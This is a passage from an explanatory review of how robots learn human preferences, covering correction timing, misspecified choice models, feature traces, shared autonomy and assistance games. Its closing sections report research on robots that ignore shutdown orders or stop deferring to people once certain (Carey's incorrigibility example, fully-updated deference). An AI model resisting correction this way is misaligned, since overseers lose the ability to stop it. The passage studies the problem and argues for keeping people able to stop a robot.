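That comparison changed both the timing of the corrections and the training method. Jiang and colleagues also varied these separately, using the smaller model and the fewest demonstrations. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rates were:

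| Corrections used | Imitation (HG-DAgger) | Preference training (PHIL) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the robot err | 37% | 31% |
| With the headset preview | 40% | 54% |
| A mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

Early corrections clearly help preference training. With a mixture of early and late corrections, imitation did almost as well, but preference training collapsed. I find that worrying for practical use, because a real supervisor will foresee some errors and miss others, so a deployed robot would probably collect a mixture.

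Training on early corrections also led to fewer unnecessary recovery movements. Late corrections include movements such as backing off and trying again, and robots that imitated these corrections made the same movements even when nothing had gone wrong. They did this 214 times in 120 successful runs, compared with 21 times for robots trained on early corrections.

### How companies use interventions

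Robot companies combine human interventions with large amounts of data from robots working alone. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Recap, the method that the robotics company Physical Intelligence uses to do this. The robot attempts a task, a person labels the outcome, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If it predicts 100 steps remaining before an action and 80 after the robot has taken 10 steps, the action saved 10 steps and counts as good. The robot's model trains on both good and bad actions, each labelled accordingly, and receives the "good" label as part of its input when controlling the robot.

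On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

Under this scheme, a low, slow route for the mug would score worse than a high, fast one even if the user preferred the low one. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts Recap to humanoids in shops, partly addresses this by labelling every human correction as good, whatever the second network estimates, even if the correction slows the robot down.

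Other projects pool experience across many robots. In *SOP* (2026), a fleet sends its attempts and people's interventions to a central computer, which updates one model for all the robots. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built on that system at the Chinese company AgiBot, using 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries, mixing cocktails and brewing tea. The robots learned from both failures and successes, and people could take over during attempts. The average success rate reached 95%, typically after a few hours of practice. The reward was 1 if the task ended successfully and 0 otherwise.

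*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends this kind of pooling to 96 robots. Operators label outcomes and reset the scene, and the stated objective is the probability of success. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes a system that updates the model during the working session and records the source of each action chunk. These records could help distinguish actions people chose from those the robot happened to take.

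### What is being aligned?

"Preference" and "alignment" mean several things in this work, and few of them involve what a particular user likes. GRAPE's preferences come from formulas that a language model wrote, and Robometer's come mostly from task outcomes. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of robot movement, whose alignment objective is to respond to instructions as people normally phrase them. This is useful, but an instruction like "bring me the mug" doesn't specify the height at which the user would like to be handed it.

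MEReQ comes closest to measuring whether a person was satisfied, because it counts how often they still felt the need to take over, but the preference itself came from the researchers. A falling takeover rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the robot has improved. People may step in less because they are tired or have lowered their expectations, as the Yale participants may have done with the incompetent robot.

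Evidence from outside the laboratory is even scarcer. Amin and colleagues' robot folded laundry in a real home, but they highlight that it kept going, which doesn't show whether the residents liked how it folded their shirts. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of research on robots that handle objects, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that unsafe behaviour can persist in tasks that nominally succeed. They count alignment as evidence of safety only when researchers tie it to a specific reduction in hazards.

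Developers can reasonably argue that users care first about whether the robot finishes the job, and only then about how it does so. For Figure's humanoids, which often left household tasks unfinished, reliability was surely the more urgent problem. Success is also easier to label than preferences about how a task is done, and people agree about it more. For example, people who prefer different routes for handing over a mug would all count dropping it as a failure.

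I think this reply is right about robots that often fail, but it weakens as robots improve. Suppose a robot delivers the mug 95% of the time and half its users like its route. Then about 48% of deliveries succeed by a route the user likes. Raising the success rate to 99% would add 2 percentage points, while learning each user's preferred route could add up to 47. The two goals can also conflict, as when GRAPE's efficient version collided more often than the original.

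Researchers could use existing robots to measure user satisfaction. They could show users two successful runs and ask which they prefer, or record how often users take over from a robot that was about to succeed.

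## What happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong?

A robot that starts with a wrong belief about somebody can often correct it by watching for longer. In their simulated left turn, Bajcsy and colleagues also tested a robot car whose initial belief favoured the wrong manoeuvre. With the planner that committed after a third of a second, the robot car overlapped the other car by 1.55 metres on average. With the planner that waited long enough to infer the driver's intention, it stayed 0.54 metres away.

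Waiting doesn't help if no setting of the parameters in the robot's model matches the person. This mismatch is called misspecification. The robot may have the wrong rule for how people choose, and then it can misread a choice even when it knows everything the person cares about. Or its list of features may lack something that matters to the person, such as the laptop, so no reward weights can represent what they want.

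### Routes that are nearly the same

Suppose the mug can pass a vase on the left or on the right, and the person likes both routes equally. The noisily rational model gives the left route a probability of 50%. If we add two equally good routes on the right, each a centimetre from the original right-hand route, the model gives each of the four routes 25%. The left route's probability has halved, although neither the route nor the person's taste has changed.

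Economists pointed out this flaw soon after Luce published his rule. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue in *LESS is More* that it matters more for robots, because an arm can follow a continuous range of routes, and many more of them pass through open space than between two nearby obstacles. The standard model therefore overestimates how often people use open space.

Their correction, LESS, divides each trajectory's exponential by its total similarity to all the available trajectories, including itself:

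P(trajectory) ∝ exp(reward) / (sum of similarities)

Similarity is 1 for two trajectories with identical features and falls towards 0 as their features diverge. If the three routes on the right are practically identical, each has a total similarity of 3, so together they count as one option and the left route returns to 50%. If each pair has a similarity of 0.5, each route's total is 2 and the left route gets 40%.

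In an online test of the model, people chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. Forty people saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% chose the left. Another 37 saw two extra paths on the right, and 41% chose the left. Based on the first group's choices, the noisily rational model predicted that 23% of the second group would choose the left, and LESS predicted 47.5%.

The 41% differed significantly from the standard prediction but not from the LESS prediction. This is fairly good evidence against the standard model but weaker evidence for LESS, because 37 people are too few to show that LESS was exactly right. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted. In addition, they chose from drawings rather than moving an arm.

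The flaw also distorts what a robot learns from a person's choice. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two hypotheses: the person likes both sides of the vase equally, or the right side is worth 1 more to them. The table shows the robot's belief after one choice, assuming the three right-hand routes are practically identical.

| Person's choice | Belief to update | Noisily rational model | LESS |
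|---|---|---|---|
| A route on the right | They prefer the right | 54% | 59% |
| The route on the left | They like both sides equally | 70% | 65% |

The standard model learns too little from a choice in a crowded region and too much from one in a sparse region.

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. Nobody knew their true reward weights, so Bobu and colleagues measured consistency instead of accuracy. A robot can't list every route a person could have taken, so it compares the demonstration with a sample of alternatives. The researchers checked how much the robot's conclusions changed when they drew a different sample. When the task was to avoid a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the standard model when each sample had 10, 30 or 100 routes, and the two were equally consistent with 300 or 1,000. But when the robot learned from all 12 people at once, the standard model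 was more consistent at the smallest sample size. Neither result shows which model was closer to the truth, because a robot can reach the same wrong conclusion every time.

### Choices that involve risk

The standard noisily rational model also assumes that people judge a risky option by its average reward. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), people stacked cups with a robot arm and could build either of two towers. The stable tower earned 20 points, while the unstable one earned 105 if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. The model cannot predict that most people will build the stable tower, because lowering β only brings the prediction closer to an even split. Yet in the laboratory, people built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

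Kwon and colleagues use cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, to replace the actual points and probabilities with the values people seem to act on. The adjustment can shrink the differences between large rewards, give losses more weight than gains and exaggerate small probabilities. The adjusted values go into the usual exponential formula. Suppose a person values points by their square root. The stable tower is then worth 4.5 and the unstable one 0.2 × 10.2, or about 2. With β at 1, the model predicts a 92% chance that they will choose the stable tower, compared with 27% under the standard model.

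Ten people at Stanford practised with the arm and then built one tower with each version of the robot. They finished sooner with the risk-aware robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance because it got in their way less. They also felt they worked more efficiently with it, but their overall preference for it was not quite statistically significant. These results are encouraging, but the study was small.

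A survey of 30 people about a driver approaching a yellow light found a similar pattern. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, while stopping meant a late fee on a rental car. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, both models predicted people's choices well. When the chance was 5%, accelerating was the better choice because the ticket would cost only $25 on average, but most people still stopped. Only the risk-aware model could account for this. When one option was much better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time, so attitudes to risk seem to matter mainly when the options are close in value.

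A person may reasonably refuse a gamble because they prefer a sure thing, but the robot still has to predict the refusal. At the table, somebody may wait for the mug to pass because of a 2% chance of a spill, even if reaching for the laptop first would be better on average. If the robot predicts that they will reach, it will stop its arm, and then both will be waiting. To predict that the person will wait, the robot needs both the chance of a spill and how bad the person thinks it would be. The risk-aware model also has more parameters, so it can overfit when the robot has little data.

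### How much a wrong rule matters

No model of human choice will ever be perfect, so robots need to learn despite small errors in the model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that they can't always. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward weights are far from the ones the robot infers. The squared error in the weights can be more than half the largest possible.

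The proof constructs this person by changing the model only in tiny intervals around the demonstrated actions. For example, somebody might like the mug low but have an odd attraction to a height of exactly 43.2 centimetres. The interval around that height is so narrow that it hardly affects their overall behaviour, but a robot that sees only that height may conclude that they like the mug high. Such a person would almost never give that demonstration, so the proof rules out a general guarantee without showing that this kind of failure is likely.

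Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual choices, averaged over the situations they encounter. The number c reflects how strongly changing the weights affects the predicted choices. The result holds only if, once increasing a weight starts to make an action less likely, increasing it further never makes that action more likely again.

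Suppose the low route is worth 1 more than the high route to the person. With β at 1, the model predicts that they will take the low route 73% of the time, but they are often distracted and take it only 60% of the time. After many choices, the robot infers a difference of about 0.4 instead of 1, a squared error of just under 0.36. The divergence is 0.04 and c is about 0.2, so the formula limits the squared error to 0.4. A more accurate model would lower this limit.

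The condition can fail even in simple tasks, such as Hong and colleagues' grid of nine squares, where moving up is best when a weight is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. For people who misjudge how their actions affect the world, another formula limits the divergence to a multiple of the size of that misjudgement. The multiple is 75,000 when there are five possible actions, rewards of up to 3 and future rewards that lose 2% of their value per step, as in one of Hong and colleagues' simulations.

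In practice, the errors were milder. The researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then used a learning algorithm to infer the pad's position from the network's behaviour. As they made the algorithm's model of the players more accurate, its estimate steadily improved, and small errors in the model did not ruin it. But the algorithm had to infer only one number, which is much easier than working out a full set of reward weights.

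Larger, systematic errors can do more damage. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When the robot assumed these people were noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may put the mug on the nearest coaster without considering a better one farther away. A robot that assumes they considered both will infer that they like the two coasters about equally.

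If the robot models the bias correctly, however, it can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In one simulation, a driver approached slower traffic, and the robot had to work out which of four sets of preferences the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the robot could learn almost nothing from their behaviour. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged unless they cared enough about speed to drive off the road and overtake. Their behaviour provided about 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify their preferences.

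Chan and colleagues found that a robot that knew the type of a person's bias, but not its strength, often did better than one using the standard model. This fits Hong and colleagues' result, since a model with roughly the right bias makes smaller errors than one with no bias. Together, the two studies suggest that designers should correct large, predictable biases first and worry less about the small errors that remain. Chan and colleagues also propose training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but their evidence comes entirely from simulations.

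### Pushing the mug away from a laptop the robot ignores

Hong and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that some value of θ describes what the person wants. Suppose the robot's only feature is the mug's closeness to the table, and the robot carries the mug over an open laptop. The person pushes the arm sideways, but the push also makes the arm dip, which adds 0.12 to the path's closeness to the table.

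With the learning rate α at 0.5, the standard update raises the robot's weight for closeness to the table by 0.06. The next delivery crosses the laptop again, a little lower, so the person pushes again. After five such pushes, the weight has risen by 0.3, and the robot has learned to carry the mug low over the laptop. One deliberate downward push that changed the feature by 0.6 would have raised the weight by the same amount. Updating only the feature that changed most, which Losey and colleagues suggest for handling accidental parts of a push, wouldn't help, because closeness to the table is the only feature available.

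*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) pointed out that when a person pushes the robot because of a feature missing from its model, the push looks like a poor way to achieve any of the goals the robot knows about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) builds on this by having the robot estimate how well its features explain each push. It treats β as confidence, as Fisac and colleagues did for forecasts of people's movements.

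The robot first works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its confidence is then

β = k / (2λ × (actual push² − smallest push²))

where k is the number of directions in which a push can act and λ is the penalty for effort. Suppose the person pushes with a force of 10 newtons, made up of about 9.8 newtons sideways and 2 downwards. A downward push of 2 newtons would have lowered the mug just as much, so the difference in the brackets is 100 − 4, or 96. If the same push had been 9.8 newtons downwards and 2 sideways, the difference would have been only 4. The robot's confidence is therefore 24 times as high for the mostly downward push.

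The robot converts this confidence into a probability, p, that its known features explain the push. To do so, it uses earlier pushes for which the researchers knew the purpose. The update becomes

θ_new = θ_old + α × p × (Φ_intended − Φ_planned)

If p is 10%, the sideways push raises the weight by 0.006 instead of 0.06. If p is 100%, the robot learns as it did before.

Twelve people tested this method on a real robot arm carrying a cup. The robot's model included the feature they had to correct in two tasks and lacked it in two others. When the feature was missing, the confidence-aware robot got significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that treated every push as reliable. When the feature was included, the two robots did about equally well. Participants also felt that the confidence-aware robot learned fewer things they hadn't meant to teach it, but they didn't think it understood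 them better or did the task better. This is consistent with the method, which limits wrong learning but doesn't help the robot learn about the missing feature.

The researchers used a similar method for demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table, and the robot tried to explain their movements using efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| What people had to do | What the robot inferred |
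|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | The correct weights with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | Low confidence in every set of weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | High confidence, from some demonstrations, that they were avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

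In the third and most worrying result, some people who kept the cup away from their body also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred the wrong reason. A longer list of features doesn't solve this, because it also gives the robot more ways to explain a push incorrectly. Bobu and colleagues suggest gathering more input from varied situations, so that no single wrong explanation fits all of it.

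In the last task, the feature was on the list, but its definition didn't match how people moved. The robot's formula favoured lowering the cup to the table immediately, whereas most people lowered it gradually. A low confidence score can therefore mean that the robot lacks a feature, has a badly defined one or uses the wrong rule for how people choose, and the designer can't tell which from the score alone.

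### Teaching the robot what it is missing

A robot that learns less from a push it can't explain will still carry the mug over the laptop. It could ask for full demonstrations, but these also involve the table, the goal and the shape of the arm, so the robot would have to work out which part was new. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) propose asking the person directly about the missing feature.

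The person demonstrates the missing feature with a "feature trace". They place the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. A small neural network then learns a score that falls along the trace. Training applies the usual formula for comparisons to pairs of positions from the trace, with the earlier position in each pair labelled as the higher-scoring one.

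A trace with 20 positions provides 190 such comparisons, so ten traces provide 1,900. Training also steers the network towards giving similar scores to all the starting positions, and similar scores to all the end positions. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and uses the push it couldn't explain earlier to set the feature's weight.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a real arm and in a simulated user study. It needed much less human input than learning from demonstrations, and the rewards it learned worked better in new situations. The method assumes that the person knows where the feature is strongest and can start there, which is easy for distance from a laptop but harder for slowing down near fragile objects. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a version that lets the person start halfway through the feature's range and label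 it accordingly.

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but has learned it badly. For example, it may recognise the laptop only in the place where the person taught it. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a way to distinguish a badly learned feature from a missing one. If the feature is badly learned, the robot modifies its existing data to cover the new layout. It asks the person for new data only if the feature is missing. This should save people from teaching the same thing twice, although the evaluation used a simulated arm.

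### Sharing a representation

A robot's representation is its internal summary of what matters in a scene, and a feature list is one kind. A network that turns camera images directly into movements also has a representation, but nobody has specified what it contains. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes how researchers compare two systems by estimating their representations and calculating how well these match. A person might see a mug above a laptop and a mug just beside it as almost equally risky. If the robot's network represents them as very different, a correction about one may not change what the robot does with the other.

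*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) argues that demonstrations can only align representations indirectly, because they show how to do a task, not what matters in it. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) recommends asking people about the representation before teaching the robot particular tasks, because the representation is simpler than the task and many tasks can share it. Someone who has taught the robot about distance from a laptop should not have to teach it again for a plate or a vase. The main obstacle is designing an interface that inexperienced people can use.

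Language may be the easiest interface, and both Abi Nader and colleagues' system and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* use it to select features. Saying "laptop" is much quicker than guiding an arm through ten traces, but the word only helps if the robot can already recognise a laptop and measure how far away it is. Traces can also teach features that are hard to put into words, such as a comfortable distance that is larger in front of a person than at their side.

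### When the wrong feature fits

A robot that learns its own features can pick up a spurious one, which matches the training data only by coincidence. Suppose the wrist turns whenever the person moves the arm away from the laptop. Distance from the laptop and wrist angle then both fit the training data. If the network relies on wrist angle, the robot may twist the mug instead of moving it away from the laptop.

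Bobu and colleagues had this kind of problem with feature traces. They planned to give the network the positions of the arm and objects and the gripper's orientation, but coincidental correlations made it surprisingly hard to train. They instead reported results for networks that used only positions or only orientations. This works when somebody knows which type of information matters, but it again relies on some of the designer's judgement that feature learning was supposed to replace.

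More varied teaching also helps. If the person moves the arm away from the laptop once without turning the wrist, that trace provides 190 comparisons that wrist angle can't explain. Asking people for their reasons, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* does, can serve the same purpose.

The confidence estimate offers little protection against spurious features. If wrist angle has matched distance from the laptop in everything the robot has seen, wrist angle will explain the person's pushes just as well as distance does, and β will stay high. The robot may discover the mistake only when somebody moves the laptop, and the mug may already be above it by then.

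## When should a robot help, hold back or ask?

A robot that is unsure of its model of a person must still choose whether to act on its best guess, leave the person in charge or ask what they want. This choice comes up constantly when a person steers a robot arm with a joystick. A typical joystick moves along only two axes, too few to set a gripper's position and angle, so the person has to keep pressing a button to switch which of the arm's movements the joystick controls. Shared autonomy reduces this work: the robot infers the person's goal from their joystick movements and adds its own action to help.

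### Blending two commands

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, compared two ways of doing this. In the more established one, called blending, the robot predicts a single goal, works out how it would move there, and mixes its command with the person's. A simple version is

movement = (1 − c) × person's command + c × robot's command

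where c rises from 0 to 1 with the robot's confidence in its prediction.

Blending the person's command with the robot's can give a worse result than following either one. If the person steers the mug to the left of a vase while the robot steers it to the right, an even blend sends it into the vase. Blending also gives little help until the robot has identified the person's goal. On a crowded table, that may not happen until the gripper has almost arrived.

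### Two cups at 60% and 40%

Javdani and colleagues' alternative, hindsight optimisation, doesn't need a single goal. For each possible movement, the robot works out how much effort would remain under each goal, then averages these amounts using its belief in the goals:

expected cost = Σ P(goal) × cost of making this movement and then finishing the task

Suppose two cups stand 40 centimetres ahead of the gripper, one 30 centimetres to the left and the other 30 centimetres to the right, so each is 50 centimetres away. The robot gives the left cup a probability of 60% and the right cup 40%. The cost function is the distance still to travel.

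| Movement of 10 cm | Distance left to left cup | Distance left to right cup | Expected distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 cm | 50.0 cm | 50.0 cm |
| Straight at the left cup | 40.0 cm | 48.2 cm | 43.3 cm |
| Straight ahead | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm |
| Straight at the right cup | 48.2 cm | 40.0 cm | 44.9 cm |

Moving ahead between the cups is better than moving toward the more likely one, because it makes good progress toward whichever cup the person wants. The best direction is about 9 degrees to the left of straight ahead. A blending robot that required 80% confidence before helping would not have helped yet.

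Suppose the person now pushes the joystick right, and someone who wants the cup on the right is three times as likely to do that as someone who doesn't. The probability that the person wants that cup rises from 40% to 67%, and the robot's path bends toward it. The robot should update its belief only from the joystick. If it also counted the arm's movement as evidence, its own help would make it more confident in whatever it already believed.

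Once the gripper is level with the cups and midway between them, no movement brings it closer to both. If the robot estimates a 60% chance that the person wants the left cup and a 40% chance that they want the right, moving 10 centimetres left would bring the gripper only 2 centimetres closer to the wanted cup on average. The robot therefore adds only a weak pull, and the person decides.

The method takes its name from scoring each movement as though the robot will learn the goal immediately afterwards. Bajcsy and colleagues used the same shortcut for learning from pushes. In this method, the shortcut makes the calculation fast enough to repeat 50 times a second. It also means the robot doesn't act to find out the goal, but this matters little with a joystick because the person keeps supplying that information.

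### Faster, but less in control

Javdani and colleagues first had ten people with experience in robotics grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. Participants finished faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimisation than with blending. Yet they felt more in control with blending and tended to prefer it, though not to a statistically significant degree. One participant disliked feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own". People who liked hindsight optimisation tended to let the robot do most of the work and nudge it towards the right object, while those who preferred blending often pushed against it.

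The second task was harder. Twenty-three people used a joystick to line up a fork with one of three bites of food, under four kinds of control: direct, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy. They felt less in control with each step up in assistance. This time they preferred hindsight optimisation to blending. It was faster, and they more often speared the bite they wanted.

The timing of the help probably explains much of the change. The tedious part of the fork task, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start. Blending took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence level required to help, whereas people using hindsight optimisation had lined up the fork after an average of 18.5 seconds. In the grasping task, the hand needed turning only near the end, when a blending robot could already identify the object the person wanted.

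Full autonomy was the fastest method, but people ranked it below direct control on average. The difference was not significant. The robot chose which bite to fetch, and one participant complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether people would mind an autonomous arm that fetched the right food. The participants were also all able-bodied. Javdani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries preferred more control over an assistive arm, but the extra autonomy in that study did not save time.

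How much control people had also affected whom they blamed. Eight people failed to spear a bite under full autonomy, and five of them criticised the algorithm. Nineteen failed at least once under direct control, and only two commented on their own performance. With either form of shared control, people did not blame the algorithm for failures.

In a third experiment, a person and the robot HERB worked side by side. The person tied ribbons around four boxes while HERB stamped them, and HERB had to avoid the box the person was working on. The researchers counted a collision when the person's hand and HERB's hand came within 8 centimetres of each other.

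| HERB's method | Trials with a collision | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 12 of 26 | 58.6 s |
| Predict a goal, then commit | 8 of 26 | 60.6 s |
| Hindsight optimisation | 0 of 26 | 65.9 s |

People's ratings depended on whether there had been a collision, not on the method. Hindsight optimisation was slowest, partly because HERB kept replanning, but avoiding someone's hands seems worth a few extra seconds.

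### One objective that only the person knows

Javdani and colleagues' model assumes that people steer as if the robot weren't helping, yet some of their participants changed how they steered once they understood the help. An assistance game allows for this by treating both sides as players. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game in which the person and the robot each choose an action at every step, and both receive the same reward:

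R(situation, person's action, robot's action; θ)

Only the person knows θ, so the robot has to infer it from what they do. When the robot learns that somebody wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for them rather than for itself, because it doesn't adopt their desires as its own.

Because the reward is shared, the person gains by teaching the robot what they value, and the best action for teaching is not always the one they would choose if they were working alone. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that saw this would probably infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. Making one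 of each is worth 0.04 less to the person, but the robot can then infer that they value the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

To teach well, the person has to know what the robot has misunderstood. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that in earlier models the person could read the robot's beliefs directly. In their version, the person estimates those beliefs from the robot's actions, then acts partly to correct them. This improved alignment in two test scenarios, but the method fails if the person acts too randomly for the robot to learn from them. The robot also has another reason to move legibly, since the person must infer its beliefs in order to correct them.

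Assistance games are hard to solve because the best action depends on everything the robot might learn later. Most early studies had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the approach up to a Minecraft-like environment with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) instead solves the game exactly, fast enough to use while the robot is running, for problems in which one step can settle the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies pairs who play repeatedly. It gives efficient algorithms whose long-run reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, and proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

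### Why uncertainty is a reason to defer

An assistance game also gives the robot a reason to let people overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person stop it. Suppose the arm is about to carry the mug past the laptop. Carrying it that way is worth 4 to the person if they are happy with the route and −6 if they aren't. Stopping is worth 0.

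If the robot is 75% sure that the person is happy with the plan, acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 on average. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 on average. The table compares the options as the robot becomes more certain. Its last column assumes that the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

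| Robot's belief that the route is fine | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.55 |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.56 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 |

A robot that is 75% sure its action is right should wait even for a fallible person. At 99%, it should wait only for somebody who errs less than about 1.5% of the time, and at 100% it has nothing to gain from waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisily rational model instead of a fixed error rate, but the pattern is the same. They think a robot is sometimes right not to wait, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers can't just make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what the person wants can't propose anything useful.

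Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with a correct model that infers what they want will do better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying.

### When the model is wrong or the doubt runs out

These results depend on the robot having the right model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how badly they can fail otherwise. In one game, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot score the −50 outcome as +54. With this error, the robot always gambles, whatever the person tells it. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the person can win in any game.

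Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it. If the designer instead hard-wires the robot to obey the order, the person can earn 0.9 on average. The danger returns if the robot can bypass the point where the person could stop it.

A robot can also lose its uncertainty by learning. Once it has watched somebody for long enough, it may reach the bottom row of the table and have no further reason to defer. If it has learned correctly, this does little harm, because it will do what the person wants anyway. If its model is wrong, it becomes certain just when the person most needs to overrule it. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Similarly, a robot could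 be unsure how high to carry the mug without ever considering that the person might not want coffee.

As a partial remedy, Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few, because they found that missing features make it less obedient than it should be, while irrelevant extra ones make it more obedient. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while testing its model. For each order, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. With the right features it almost always would, so frequent disagreement suggests that a feature is missing and that the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

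Carey replies that a robot that can detect some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has others. For example, a person who gives a robot ten orders about mugs may learn nothing about how it would handle a knife. His objection seems right with regard to safety. A well-designed robot has a good reason to pause when it is uncertain, but people also need to be able to stop a badly designed one, even if its estimate of their wishes is wrong.

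### Asking when more than one answer is plausible

A robot can ask what a spoken instruction means, but it first has to detect its own uncertainty. Language models often give wrong answers with high confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with KnowNo, a method that does not assume the model's confidence is accurate.

Suppose the person says "put the mug on the coaster" and there are two coasters. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the robot keeps every option above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose among the remaining options. With a threshold of 30%, the robot would ask when the two coasters scored 50% and 38%, but would act when they scored 80% and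 12%.

The threshold comes from a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios, labelled the correct action in each, and recorded the probability the model had given that action. To succeed in 85% of new scenarios, the robot needs a threshold low enough to keep the correct action in about 85% of the 400. They set it slightly lower, to have a 99% chance that a threshold calculated from 400 scenarios would meet the target.

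The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the robot then asks more often. In a kitchen test, the robot needed help in 67% of scenarios with one Google model and 86% with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. A version of the method also covers multi-step plans.

The guarantee covers only the choice of action, and it holds only if the new scenarios resemble the test ones and the person answers the robot's questions correctly. It doesn't cover a camera that misses a coaster or a gripper that drops the mug. In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee is also an average, so a robot could meet an 85% target while getting every request about hot drinks wrong, if such requests were rare enough.

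CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes a monitor, developed with Siemens in 2026, that warns an operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely. The researchers hope robots will eventually use it themselves to avoid such situations. The monitor can't determine which coaster a person meant, so a home robot would need to check both its physical limits and what the person wants.

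### What a question costs

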